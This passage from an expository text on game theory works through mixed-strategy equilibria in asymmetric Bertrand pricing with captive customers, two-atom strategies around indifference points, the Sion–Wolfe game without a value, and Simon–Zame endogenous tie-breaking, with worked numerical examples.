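The proof depends on the customer's limit of 4, which keeps the firms' prices from rising indefinitely. If the customer would pay any price, the firms could have an equilibrium in which both make large profits. Suppose that, for every price p of 3 or more, firm 2 charges more than p with probability 3/p and firm 1 does so with probability 2/(p − 1). Every price from 3 upwards then earns firm 1 an average of 3 and firm 2 an average of 2, and lower prices earn less. The proof doesn't work here because there is no highest price to start from.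 Kartik rules out equilibria of this kind, which Baye and Morgan constructed in 1999, by assuming that each firm has an optimal monopoly price.

Hoernig reaches a similar conclusion for any number of identical firms. Every equilibrium gives all firms zero profit if possible profits are bounded, a firm earns less by tying than by winning alone, and a single seller can always cut its price slightly without a sudden drop in profit. Two firms with positive profits would need to share an atom at their highest price. Mixing does not always produce an equilibrium, though. Hoernig gives an example with increasing returns to scale that has none, pure or mixed.

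Allison and Lepore treat pricing as a contest in which a lower price is a higher bid, and find two types of equilibrium. In the first, the firms' price ranges have the same lower end, and each firm earns what it would earn by serving the market alone at that price. Blume's equilibrium is of this type, with a lower end of 1 and profits of 1 and 0. In the second, the low-cost firm always charges the high-cost firm's lowest average cost, and the high-cost firm mixes over a range of prices that begins below that cost. The second type is possible because in their model a firm may decline to sell at a loss.

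Their general existence theorem makes an assumption about ties that Blume's equilibrium does not need. If one firm prefers winning at some price to losing, and the other does not, they assume that the first firm wins a tie at that price. In the example, firm 1 would win every tie at a price of 1. One of their examples of equilibrium strategies also depends on this rule. With the numbers used here, firm 2 would charge exactly 1 at least three quarters of the time. If a coin toss broke ties, firm 1 would respond by charging slightly less than 1.

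### Why would the high-cost firm mix?

Blume's equilibrium requires firm 2, which never sells anything, to randomise its price in a way that keeps firm 1's price down. Firm 2 would also earn nothing if it always charged 3, but firm 1 would then want to charge just under 3, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. A player in a mixed equilibrium is always indifferent between the actions it uses, but here firm 2 is indifferent between all prices from 1 upwards, and its own payoff gives it no reason to randomise in this way.

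One answer is to give each firm a few captive customers, who buy from it without looking at the other firm's price. Most studies of such models assume equal costs. *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (2026) sets out the standard equilibrium with two firms, which Narasimhan derived in 1988. Suppose 30% of customers are captive to one firm and 10% to the other, while the remaining 60% compare prices. The firm with more captives has more to lose by cutting its price, and charges the monopoly price with probability (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.22. With equal costs, this probability falls to zero as the captive groups shrink to nothing.

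With different costs, it does not. Myatt and Ronayne (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix (or Appendix S) for 'Asymmetric Models of Sales'*, work out the equilibrium for firms that differ in both costs and captives. Their method applies easily to the two firms with costs of 0 and 1. Suppose there is one unit of shoppers, who compare prices, and each firm has λ captives, where λ is a small number such as 0.01. Every customer will pay up to 4.

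Firm 2 can charge 4, sell only to its captives and earn 3λ. It will not charge a price that would earn less than this even if it won all the shoppers. The lowest price it will charge, b, therefore satisfies (1 + λ)(b − 1) = 3λ, which gives b = (1 + 4λ)/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.01, this is about 1.03. Firm 1 can win all the shoppers by charging just under b, so it earns (1 + λ)b = 1 + 4λ.

Both firms mix over prices from b to 4. Firm 1 must earn the same amount at every price it uses, so firm 2's distribution G satisfies

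p(λ + 1 − G(p)) = 1 + 4λ, or 1 − G(p) = (1 + 4λ)/p − λ.

As p approaches 4, the right-hand side approaches 1/4, whatever λ is. Firm 2 therefore has an atom of size 1/4 at the monopoly price. Firm 2 must also be indifferent between its prices, so firm 1's distribution F satisfies

(p − 1)(λ + 1 − F(p)) = 3λ, or 1 − F(p) = λ(4 − p)/(p − 1).

This approaches zero at 4, so firm 1 has no atom there and the firms never tie. With λ = 0.01, firm 1 charges more than 1.50 only 5% of the time, while firm 2 charges more than 2 about half the time.

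Now let the captives disappear. For any fixed price above 1, the probability that firm 1 charges more than that price falls to zero, so its strategy converges to charging 1 for certain. Firm 2's strategy converges to

1 − G(p) = 1/p for p from 1 up to 4, with the remaining probability of 1/4 at 4 itself.

This is the limit that the requirement on G allows. Firm 1 would earn 1 at any price from 1 to just under 4, so firm 2 charges the highest prices it can without giving firm 1 a reason to raise its own.

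Myatt and Ronayne published the general result in December 2025 as *Bertrand competition and captive customers*. *Revisiting Bertrand Competition with Captive Customers*, a research centre's summary of the paper, reports that the most efficient firm serves everyone at a price equal to the second-lowest cost in the limit, and that every other firm charges more than its own cost and sometimes charges the monopoly price. In *The thrango and the tiger*, Ronayne (2026) calls this the "law of monopoly pricing" and says that high-cost firms price this way because they hope for an occasional inattentive buyer.

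The captives support Blume's outcome more strongly than his particular strategies. With vanishing captives, firm 2 charges more than 2 half the time, which it never does under a uniform distribution with h at most 1. Firm 2 is still indifferent between the prices it uses, but while it has any captives, it is no longer indifferent to what happens when firm 1 makes the sale, and its distribution is no longer arbitrary. With three or more firms, several high-cost firms may compete with the efficient one at different prices, and how each of them mixes can depend on the order in which their captives disappear.

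## Placing atoms just either side of an indifference point

In Blume's equilibrium, the high-cost firm deters its rival from changing price by randomizing its own price over an interval. In some other games, two atoms are enough to deter another player from changing its choice.

### A choice between two options

Player 1 chooses a number x, and player 2 chooses L or R without seeing it. Player 2 prefers R if x is above some number t and L if x is below t. At t, the *indifference point*, both options are equally good. For example, suppose R pays player 2 x − t more than L. If player 1 chooses t − δ and t + δ with probability 1/2 each, R pays δ more than L half the time and δ less half the time, so player 2 is indifferent even though player 1 never chooses t.

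Player 1 can also give the two atoms unequal probabilities. If t + δ has probability w, R gives player 2 (2w − 1)δ more on average. With w = 0.7, player 2 prefers R by 0.004 when δ = 0.01 and by 0.0004 when δ = 0.001. Player 1 can therefore make player 2 strictly prefer either option with atoms arbitrarily close to t, but the preference weakens as the atoms get closer.

Equal weights on the two atoms may not balance if R's advantage over L isn't linear in x. Suppose R's payoff exceeds L's by x² − 0.25, so the indifference point is 0.50. The difference is 0.11 at x = 0.60 and −0.09 at x = 0.40, so player 1 has to choose 0.60 with probability 0.45 to make the expected difference zero. For atoms at 0.51 and 0.49, the probability of the higher one is 0.495.

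Choosing t itself would also leave player 2 indifferent, so the two atoms are useful only if player 1 does badly at t. Radzik (2013), in *Poor convexity and Nash equilibria in games*, gives an example with continuous payoffs. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from [0, 1]. Player 2 earns y² − 2xy, so their best response is 1 if x is below 1/2, 0 if x is above 1/2, and either 0 or 1 if x is exactly 1/2. Player 1 earns (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y) if x and y are on the same side of 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

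Player 1 earns nothing at the indifference point, and Radzik shows that player 1 must randomize in any equilibrium. In one equilibrium, both players choose 0 and 1 with equal probability. Player 1's average choice is then 1/2, which keeps player 2 indifferent, and player 1 earns 1/2. The atoms are at the ends of the interval because player 1 earns more the further they are from 1/2.

### A game where player 1 wants to be close to the point

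In the next game, which is invented for illustration, player 1 wants the atoms to be as close together as possible. Both players choose from [0, 1], and their payoffs are

- player 1: 1 if x ≠ y and 0 if x = y, minus |x − 1/2|;
- player 2: −(x − y)².

Player 1 wants to be near 1/2 but not at the same number as player 2, who wants to be as close to player 1 as possible. If player 1's strategy has mean m and variance s², player 2's expected payoff is

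−s² − (y − m)².

Player 2 can't affect the variance, so their only best response is y = m. In any equilibrium, player 2 therefore chooses the mean of x with certainty.

If m is not 1/2, player 1 earns 1 by choosing 1/2 and less by choosing any other number. Player 1 must then choose 1/2 with certainty, which makes the mean m equal to 1/2, a contradiction. If m is 1/2, player 1 earns 0 by choosing 1/2 and 1 − |x − 1/2| by choosing any other x. The latter payoff approaches 1 as x approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, so player 1 has no best response. The game therefore has no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

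Suppose instead that player 1 chooses 1/2 − δ and 1/2 + δ with equal probability. The mean is 1/2, so player 2's best response is 1/2. Player 1 never ties and earns 1 − δ, which is within δ of the supremum. With δ = 0.01, player 1 earns 0.99 and could gain less than 0.01 by moving both choices closer to 1/2.

A single atom at 1/2 + δ doesn't keep player 2 at 1/2, because player 2's best response is to also play 1/2 + δ. The players then tie, and player 1 earns −δ instead of 1 − δ.

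If player 1 chooses 0.51 and player 2 chooses 0.50, however, player 2 could gain only 0.0001 by following to 0.51, so this pair is also a 0.01-equilibrium. The advantage of two atoms is that player 2 has nothing to gain by deviating, and only player 1 falls short of a best response. On a grid, player 1 can reach a best response too.

### The same game on a grid

Let both players choose from a grid of equally spaced numbers that includes 1/2, with a spacing of d. Suppose player 1 chooses 1/2 + d with probability w and 1/2 − d otherwise. The mean of x is then

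1/2 + (2w − 1)d.

Player 2 wants the grid point closest to the mean. The point 1/2 is closest if the mean is within d/2 of it, so w can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. If player 2 chooses 1/2, player 1 earns 1 − d at either neighbouring point, 0 at 1/2 and at most 1 − 2d anywhere else. The strategies are therefore an exact equilibrium.

For example, let d = 0.01 and w = 0.70. The mean is 0.504, and player 2 loses 0.00010 on average by choosing 0.50 and 0.00012 by choosing 0.51. With w = 0.80, player 2 would lose only 0.00008 by choosing 0.51, so it would choose 0.51 instead.

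The game on the grid has no other equilibria. Player 2 must sometimes choose 1/2, since otherwise player 1 would always choose it and player 2 would do better by choosing it too. Suppose player 2 sometimes chooses 1/2 + d as well. For 1/2 and 1/2 + d both to be best responses, the mean of x must be halfway between them. But player 1 does better at 1/2 − d than at any point above 1/2, so the mean cannot be above 1/2. The same argument rules out mixing between 1/2 and 1/2 − d.

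If 1/2 falls midway between two grid points, the game still has an equilibrium, though a slightly different one. With the grid 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, player 1 can choose 0.51 with probability 3/4 and 0.47 with probability 1/4, while player 2 chooses 0.49 with probability 0.98 and 0.51 with probability 0.02. The mean of x is 0.50, so player 2 is indifferent between 0.49 and 0.51. Player 1 earns 0.97 from either 0.47 or 0.51, and no more from any other grid point.

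As d shrinks to 0 on the grids that include 1/2, player 1's two atoms merge, and the strategies converge weakly to choosing 1/2 for certain. Player 1's equilibrium payoff, 1 − d, tends to 1, but player 1 gets 0 if both players choose 1/2. Khan and colleagues name two conditions for a limit of grid equilibria to be an equilibrium: the equilibrium payoffs must converge to the payoffs of the limit strategies, and the payoffs from deviating must not jump up. Only the first condition fails here, because player 1 is always to one side of 1/2 on the grids but exactly at 1/2 in the limit.

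Giving player 1 a payoff of 1 at the tie (1/2, 1/2) restores the equilibrium. If both players choose 1/2, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0, and neither can ever get more. A payoff of 0.99 would not be enough, because player 1 could still get more by moving slightly away from 1/2. The payoffs at all other ties can stay the same. Simon and Zame's theorem is about choosing payoffs at ties in this way for games in general.

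### How many atoms, and with what weights

The idea of balancing one player's choice with a few atoms goes back to the early years of game theory. *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-off* (Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley, 1949) studies zero-sum games in which player 2 pays player 1 M(x, y). If M is continuous, and convex in player 2's choice y, player 2 can play optimally with a single action y\*. When y is a number from an interval, player 1 can play optimally by mixing at most two actions.

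If neither of player 1's two actions is optimal alone, one gives player 2 a reason to raise y and the other a reason to lower it. Their weights must make the two slopes cancel at y\*:

λ M′(x₁, y\*) + (1 − λ) M′(x₂, y\*) = 0,

where M′ is the slope of M in y. For example, suppose both players choose from [0, 1] and player 2 pays (x − y)². Player 2 then chooses 1/2, and player 1 chooses 0 and 1 with equal probability and receives 1/4.

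If player 2's squared loss is multiplied by four when y is below x, player 2 chooses 2/3, and player 1 chooses 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. At y = 2/3, the slope of player 2's loss is 4/3 if x = 0 and −8/3 if x = 1, so the expected slope is zero. Player 2 therefore chooses a point above the mean of x, which is 1/3, whereas with an unweighted squared loss they would choose the mean.

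Player 1 may need three atoms when player 2 chooses a point in a plane, and n + 1 atoms when player 2 chooses a point in n dimensions. Bohnenblust and colleagues also show that m atoms are enough if player 2 has only m options.

Radzik credits a similar result for non-zero-sum games to Parthasarathy and Raghavan's *Equilibria of continuous two-person games* (1975). If both players choose from [0, 1], payoffs are continuous and one player's payoff is concave in their own action, there is an equilibrium in which that player uses one action and the other uses at most two. The invented game has the same form, with player 2's payoff concave in their own action, but player 1's payoff isn't continuous, so the theorem does not apply.

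Radzik (1993), in *Nash equilibria of discontinuous non-zero-sum two-person games*, requires payoffs only to be bounded, not continuous. An exact equilibrium may then not exist, but for every ε > 0 there is an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses at most two actions. The player with the concave payoff may now need two actions, but they can be less than ε apart.

Another invented game, about forecasting, shows why that player may need two atoms so close together. Player 1 states a probability x that player 2 will choose 1 rather than 0, and loses (x − y)², where y is player 2's choice. Player 2 doesn't see the forecast. They earn 1 by choosing 1 if x is at most 1/2, or by choosing 0 if x is higher, and otherwise earn nothing.

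Player 1's only best response is to state the true probability, which is a single number. If that number is at most 1/2, player 2 chooses 1 for certain, and if it is higher, player 2 chooses 0 for certain. The forecast is wrong in both cases, so no equilibrium exists.

Now suppose player 2 tosses a coin and player 1 forecasts 1/2 and 1/2 + δ with equal probability. Player 2 earns 1/2 from either option, so cannot gain by changing. Player 1 could gain only δ²/2 by always forecasting 1/2.

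In this game, a single atom doesn't give even an approximate equilibrium. If player 1 always states the same number, player 2 can earn 1 by making the right choice. If player 2 nearly always makes that choice, the forecast is off by almost 1/2 or more, and player 1 would gain a lot by changing it. Player 2's preference also jumps at 1/2 instead of passing smoothly through zero. If player 1 puts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on atoms either side of 1/2, player 2 expects to earn 0.4 more from one option than from the other, however close together the atoms are.

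### Targets, elections and duels

On a grid, a player may need two neighbouring actions because the action that would make the other player indifferent is not on the grid. Benjamin and Goldman (1994), in *Localization of Optimal Strategies in Certain Games*, prove that if one player in a zero-sum game chooses a whole number and has a payoff that is concave in it, that player has an optimal strategy that uses at most two consecutive numbers. If the payoffs extend to a concave function of a continuous choice, these are the whole numbers on either side of the continuous optimum.

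The main example is a 1949 model by Shapley. A bomb is on one of two aircraft, and the attacker doesn't know which. One aircraft escorts the other, and the protected plane is harder to hit while the escort survives. The attacker sends fighters one at a time and decides how many should attack the escort before the rest switch to the protected plane. Once either aircraft is destroyed, the remaining fighters attack the other.

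Suppose there are two fighters. Each has a 1/4 chance of hitting the protected plane while the escort survives, and a 1/2 chance of a hit otherwise. The attacker's chances of destroying the bomb are:

| Attacks on the escort before switching | Bomb on the protected plane | Bomb on the escort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The defender should put the bomb on the escort if the attacker never starts by attacking the escort, and on the other plane if the attacker always starts with one attack on the escort. The defender is indifferent somewhere between 0 and 1 initial attacks on the escort, at 5/7 if we draw straight lines between the rows. The attacker can't make 5/7 of an attack, but can make one with probability 5/7 and none with probability 2/7. The chance of destroying the bomb is then about 0.39 whichever plane carries it, and no other strategy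 guarantees as much.

*Analysis of the N Card Le Her* (2019) applies the same result to a card game in which players decide whether to keep a card or swap it. In optimal play, a player keeps every card above a critical one, swaps every card below it, and may randomise with the critical card. Randomising with that card amounts to mixing between two neighbouring cut-offs.

Elections can have the same conflict as the invented game. In *Candidate quality in a Downsian model with a continuous policy space*, Aragones and Xefteris (2012) study two candidates who care only about winning, one of whom has an advantage unrelated to policy. If both offer the same policy, voters prefer the advantaged candidate, so the other needs to offer a different one. In equilibrium, the advantaged candidate always takes the expected median voter's ideal position, and the disadvantaged candidate mixes symmetrically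 around it. This equilibrium requires voters' utilities to be concave and the median's distribution to have a single peak and a small enough variance relative to the advantage.

Aragones and Palfrey (2002) find an equilibrium in a related model where the advantaged candidate also randomises, but takes more moderate positions than the rival. As the advantage shrinks to zero, both strategies converge to the expected median. Unlike in the invented game, the limit is still an equilibrium. Both candidates can stay at the median because, without an advantage, a tie gives each an even chance of winning.

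In duels, players place probability close to a critical moment, but only on one side of it. Positselskaya (2007), in *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions*, studies duels where each player knows when the other has fired and shots become more accurate over time. For example, suppose each player has one shot, which succeeds with probability t if fired at time t, where t runs from 0 to 1. A player gets 3 if only they succeed, −1 if only the other does, and 0 if both succeed at once or neither does. A player whose opponent has fired and missed can wait until time 1 and succeed for certain.

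A player who fires first at time t earns 3t − (1 − t) = 4t − 1 on average. If the opponent fires first at time t, the player earns 3(1 − t) − t = 3 − 4t on average. Both amounts equal 1 at the critical moment, t = 1/2. If both players fire then, each expects only 1/2, so each would rather let the other fire first. But if one plans to wait, the other would also like to wait a little, to improve their aim.

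Positselskaya has each player draw a firing time uniformly from a short interval starting at the critical moment. If that interval runs from 1/2 to 1/2 + δ, the players fire together with probability zero and each has an expected payoff of exactly 1. The best deviation is to fire at 1/2 + δ/3, which adds 2δ/3 to that payoff. Positselskaya proves that strategies of this kind form an ε-equilibrium for any number of shots, and for players who differ in accuracy and in what they stand to win or lose.

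### When the other player moves

If player 2's payoff is continuous, replacing an atom at a point with two atoms very close to it changes the payoff from each of player 2's actions very little. An action that was a best response to the point is therefore still almost a best response. For it to remain exactly a best response, the effects of the two atoms have to balance, and if player 2 chooses from a continuum, the shape of the payoff also matters.

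Suppose we change player 2's payoff in the first invented game to −√|x − y|, which is continuous but not concave in y. If player 1 chooses 0.49 and 0.51 with equal probability, player 2 loses 0.10 by choosing 0.50. Player 2 loses only about 0.07 on average by choosing 0.51, since the loss is zero half the time and about 0.14 otherwise, and so moves onto one of the atoms. With a payoff of −|x − y|, every number from 0.49 to 0.51 is equally good for player 2, but if one atom has even slightly more probability than the other, it becomes the only best response.

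The shape of player 2's payoff matters less when player 2 has only two options, because player 2 can't move slightly towards an atom. Player 1 can also choose weights that make the two options equally good for player 2, even if player 2's payoff jumps at the indifference point, as it does in the forecasting game.

The device fails when player 2 has a continuous choice and gains by slightly undercutting an atom. In the pricing game with two shops, suppose one shop tries to keep the other at 0.50 by charging 0.49 and 0.51 with equal probability. At 0.50, the other shop makes the sale half the time and earns 0.25 on average. At 0.489, it always makes the sale and earns 0.489. Moving the atoms closer together doesn't help, because the gain from undercutting both then approaches 0.25 instead of zero.

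Changing the weights doesn't help either, because the other shop could slightly raise any price between the two atoms without losing a sale.

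## A game without even an approximate equilibrium: Sion and Wolfe

The game in Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe's *On a Game Without a Value* (1957) has no ε-equilibrium when ε is small, unlike Lebrun's auction and the invented games of the last section.

### Two battlefields

Two players each divide one unit of force between two battlefields. The larger force wins a battlefield, and equal forces tie. Player 2 also has half a unit fixed on the second battlefield. If player 1 sends x to the first battlefield and player 2 sends y, their forces on the second are 1 − x and 3/2 − y.

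Each player scores 1 for a battlefield won, −1 for one lost and 0 for a tie. Sion and Wolfe then add 1 to player 1's score and subtract 1 from player 2's, which changes nobody's incentives. Player 1 receives

- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2, when player 2 wins both battlefields;
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2, when player 2 wins one and ties the other;
- 1 otherwise, when each player wins one.

Player 2 receives the negative of this. For example, if x = 0.3 and y = 0.6, player 2 wins the first battlefield by 0.6 to 0.3 and the second by 0.9 to 0.7, so player 1 receives −1.

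Player 1 can send everything to the first battlefield (x = 1), which wins it unless player 2 does the same. But if player 2 plays 1, any x below 1/2 wins player 1 the second battlefield. So player 2 would like to mix 1 with a lower number that beats every x below 1/2. No such number exists, because a number that beats x = 0 must be below 1/2, and player 1 can then beat it with an x between that number and 1/2.

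### What each player can guarantee

Suppose player 1 plays 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If y is strictly between 0 and 1/2, player 1 receives −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 on average. If y = 1, playing 0 wins and playing 1 ties, so the average is again 1/3. Every other y gives player 1 at least 2/3 on average, so player 1 can guarantee an average of 1/3.

No strategy guarantees player 1 more than 1/3. Suppose player 2 knows player 1's probabilities, but not the number player 1 will draw. Player 2 can play 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/2 − η with probability 1/3, where η is a small positive number. Player 1 then gets −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 from any x below 1/2 − η, 1/3 from x = 1/2 or x = 1, and −1/3 from any x strictly between 1/2 and 1. Player 1 gets more than 1/3 only when x is at least 1/2 − η and less than 1/2. Whatever strategy player 1 uses, the probability of that interval shrinks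 to zero as η does, so player 2 can hold player 1 as close to 1/3 as they like.

Player 2, in turn, can hold player 1 to 3/7 by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Player 1's average payoff is then:

| Player 1's number | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3/7 |
| between 0 and 1/4 | 1/7 |
| 1/4 | 2/7 |
| between 1/4 and 1/2 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 1/7 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | −1/7 |
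| 1 | 3/7 |

Any other number strictly between 0 and 1/2 would do as well as 1/4.

Player 2 cannot do better than this either. If player 1 knows player 2's probabilities, player 1 can play 0, 1/2 − η and 1 with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. This earns at least 3/7 unless y is at least 1/2 − η but less than 1/2, and player 1 can again choose η to make that as unlikely as they like. For example, y = 1/2 ties with 0, beats 1/2 − η and loses to 1, which gives player 1 −1/7 + 4/7 = 3/7.

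The game's *lower value*, the most player 1 can guarantee, is 1/3. Its *upper value*, the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1, is 3/7. A game has a *value* when the two are equal. Here they differ by 2/21, because a player who knows the other's strategy can place an atom closer to 1/2.

### Why the gap rules out ε-equilibria

Suppose a pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium and gives player 1 an average of v. Against player 2's strategy, player 1 can get at least 3/7, or as close to it as they like. If no deviation gains more than ε, v must therefore be at least 3/7 − ε. Player 2 can hold player 1 as close to 1/3 as they like, so v can be at most 1/3 + ε. Together these require

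3/7 − ε ≤ 1/3 + ε, or ε ≥ 1/21.

The game does have a 1/21-equilibrium. Player 2 uses the mixture of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 above, while player 1 plays 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Player 1 receives 8/21, halfway between the two values. Neither player can gain more than 1/21 by deviating; player 1 gains that much by always playing 0, and player 2 by always playing 1.

*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) cites a theorem of Tijs that any two-person zero-sum game has a value if and only if it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

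### The game on a grid

If the players must choose from a finite grid, the game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and therefore a value. Khan and colleagues solve it on fine grids by removing weakly dominated actions in turn. With both players restricted to hundredths, the steps are:

1. For player 1, 1 is always at least as good as any number from 0.50 to 0.99. For player 2, 0.49 is at least as good as any lower number.
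2. Once player 1's numbers from 0.50 to 0.99 are gone, 0.50 is at least as good for player 2 as any number from 0.51 to 0.99.
3. Player 2 now has only 0.49, 0.50 and 1 left. Against these, 0.49 is at least as good for player 1 as any number from 0.01 to 0.48.

Three actions remain for each player, with these payoffs to player 1:

| | Player 2: 0.49 | Player 2: 0.50 | Player 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
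| **Player 1: 0** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Player 1: 0.49** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Player 1: 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In equilibrium, each player uses their three actions, in the order shown, with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Each of player 1's actions then earns 0.4, so this is the value of the game. On a grid of thousandths, 0.499 replaces 0.49 and nothing else changes.

These strategies do badly if the opponent can choose a number not on the grid. If player 2 could play 0.495, they would beat both 0 and 0.49, and player 1's equilibrium mixture would earn only 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2. If player 1 could play 0.495 against player 2's mixture, they would earn 1/5 − 1/5 + 3/5 = 0.6. Each player can safely put an atom at 0.49 only because the opponent cannot choose a number between 0.49 and 0.50.

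The weak limit of the grid strategies is not an equilibrium. As the grid becomes finer, the atom just below 1/2 merges with 1/2. In the limit, player 1 plays 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and player 2 plays 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5. Aspect and Ewerhart point out that player 1 could earn 3/5 by playing 0, while player 2 could hold player 1 to 1/5 by playing 1. Finitely additive strategies avoid this problem by keeping the atom's probability on actions just below 1/2.

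### Who can get closer to 1/2

Now suppose the players have different grids, and player 2's highest number below 1/2 is above player 1's. Only the middle entry in the first column of the table changes. When both players choose their highest number below 1/2, player 2 wins both battlefields, so player 1 receives −1 instead of 0. For player 1, 0 is now at least as good as their number just below 1/2, so player 1 can drop that number. Player 2 can then drop 1/2, because their own number just below 1/2 does at least as well. In the game that remains, player 1 plays 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Player 2 plays their number just below 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, and the value is 1/3.

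If player 1 can get closer, the same entry becomes 1 and the value is 3/7. Aspect and Ewerhart get the same two values by restricting only one player to a grid that includes 1/2. The value is 1/3 if player 1 is restricted and 3/7 if player 2 is.

All these cases fit one formula. Let c be player 1's payoff when both players choose their highest number below 1/2. Making each player indifferent between their three actions gives a value of

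v = (2 + c)/(5 + 2c),

which is 1/3 for c = −1, 2/5 for c = 0 and 3/7 for c = 1. The lower and upper values of the continuous game are therefore the two extremes, in which one of the players always gets closer.

Yanovskaya (1970), in *The solution of the infinite zero-sum two-person games infinite-additive strategies*, proved that every zero-sum game with bounded payoffs has a value if the players may use finitely additive strategies and payoffs are suitably defined. Her definition uses a midpoint rule to set payoffs at discontinuities. According to Khan and colleagues, it gives the Sion–Wolfe game a value of √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Player 1 plays 0 with probability about 0.24, just below 1/2 with probability about 0.17, and 1 with probability about 0.59. Player 2 plays just below 1/2 with probability about 0.17, 1/2 with probability about 0.24, and 1 with probability about 0.59.

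Those probabilities are an equilibrium only if c is also √2 − 1. Player 1 then receives the value of the whole game when both players are just below 1/2, as if they had to replay it. A lottery in which player 1 is the closer one about 71% of the time would give the same expected payoff. Khan and colleagues object that midpoint rules can ignore the payoffs near the discontinuity, and the objection seems fair here. A replay is a coherent rule, but nothing in the battlefield story calls for one, or for a lottery with those odds. Identical grids at least have a clear interpretation, which is that both commanders can divide their forces equally finely.

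### Changing the head start

The gap depends on player 2's head start being exactly 1/2. If it is 0.6 instead, player 2's choice of 1 loses only to an x below 0.4, and a choice of 0.5 beats every such x, including 0. Player 2 can therefore play 0.5 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, and the players no longer compete to get closer to a point. The game then has an equilibrium and a value of 1/3.

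If the head start is 0.4, player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by playing 0, 0.4 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by playing 0.39, 0.79 and 1 with the same probabilities. Aspect and Ewerhart prove that the value is 1/2 for every head start between 1/3 and 1/2, and 1/3 for every head start between 1/2 and 1.

This jump can make a grid misleading. On a grid of ninths, no two numbers differ by exactly 1/2, so the second battlefield can never be tied. To keep a tie possible, a modeller might round the head start to 4/9 or 5/9. Aspect and Ewerhart find that the value is 1/2 with a head start of 4/9 and 1/3 with 5/9. The value is 3/7 if the head start stays at 1/2, and 2/5 if differences of 4/9 and 5/9 both count as ties.

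The same four values appear on finer grids of this kind, however close the rounded head start is to 1/2. When the head start is rounded down, the value remains 1/2, which is above the upper value of the continuous game. This happens because rounding replaces the game with a nearby one that has a different value.

### Changing a single payoff

A different tie-breaking rule can also give the game an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 wins the second battlefield when x = 0 and y = 1/2, where both players have a force of 1. Player 1 then receives −1 at that tie instead of 0, so player 2 now has a number, 1/2, that beats every x below 1/2. In equilibrium, player 1 plays 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, player 2 plays 1/2 and 1 with the same probabilities, and the value is 1/3.

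Other ties can be changed to help player 1. Suppose the payoff at (0, 1/2) stays at 0, but player 1 gets −1 at (1/2, 1/2) and 1 at (1/2, 1). Against 1/2 and 1, choosing 1/2 now gives player 1 the same payoffs as choosing a number just below 1/2. Player 1 can guarantee 3/7 by playing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, and player 2's mixture of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 still prevents player 1 from getting more. Both rules produce an equilibrium, but the value of the game differs between them.

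*A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game* (Boudreau and Schwartz, 2019) restores an equilibrium by changing the payoff at (1, 0) from 1 to 0. Both players then play 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, and the value is 1/3. In the original game, player 1 could earn 2/3 against this mixture by always playing 1. Boudreau and Schwartz call (1, 0) a "hiding spot" for player 1 and find similar points in other games without equilibria. But this repair changes who wins the first battlefield at a point where it is not tied. Player 1 clearly wins it at (1, 0), and the payoff is also 1 at every nearby pair of numbers.

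Hiding spots matter only once the players mix. This is consistent with Carmona (2003): *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* shows that the game meets a standard existence condition in single actions but not in mixed strategies.

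## Simon and Zame: the tie-breaking rule as part of the solution

The Sion–Wolfe game has an equilibrium if we change the payoff at a single tie, and Lebrun's auction has one if bidder 2 wins every tie. In both games a suitable tie-breaking rule was easy to find by inspection. Leo Simon and William Zame proved in 1990 that such a rule exists for a very large class of games.

Simon and Zame start from the idea that payoffs usually jump because the underlying problem doesn't fully determine them. If customers go to the nearest shop, for example, we still don't know where they go when two shops share a location. Simon and Zame specify only a set of possible payoffs at each tie, rather than fixing a rule in advance. A solution is a rule that picks one of these payoffs at each tie, together with mixed strategies that form a Nash equilibrium under that rule.

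### Two shops and a border

Customers are spread evenly along a street from 0 to 1, and each goes to the nearer of two shops. Licences restrict shop 1 to [0, 0.8] and shop 2 to [0.8, 1], and each shop wants as many customers as possible. If shop 1 locates at x and shop 2 at y, with x < y, shop 1 serves everyone to the left of the midpoint, so its share is (x + y)/2 and shop 2's is 1 − (x + y)/2. The shops can tie only when both choose 0.8.

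Khan and colleagues analyse this game with an equal split at the tie. Wherever shop 1 is, shop 2 loses customers by moving right, so it should always locate at 0.8. Shop 1 then gets 0.795 by locating at 0.79 and 0.7995 by locating at 0.799, but only 0.5 at 0.8. Shop 1 therefore has no best response, and the game has no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

Suppose shop 1 gets a share s at the tie. By moving slightly left, shop 1 can get a share as close to 0.8 as it likes, so it will stay at the border only if s is at least 0.8. By moving slightly right, shop 2 can get a share as close to 0.2 as it likes, so it will stay only if 1 − s is at least 0.2, which means s is at most 0.8. The only split that keeps both shops at the border is therefore (0.8, 0.2).

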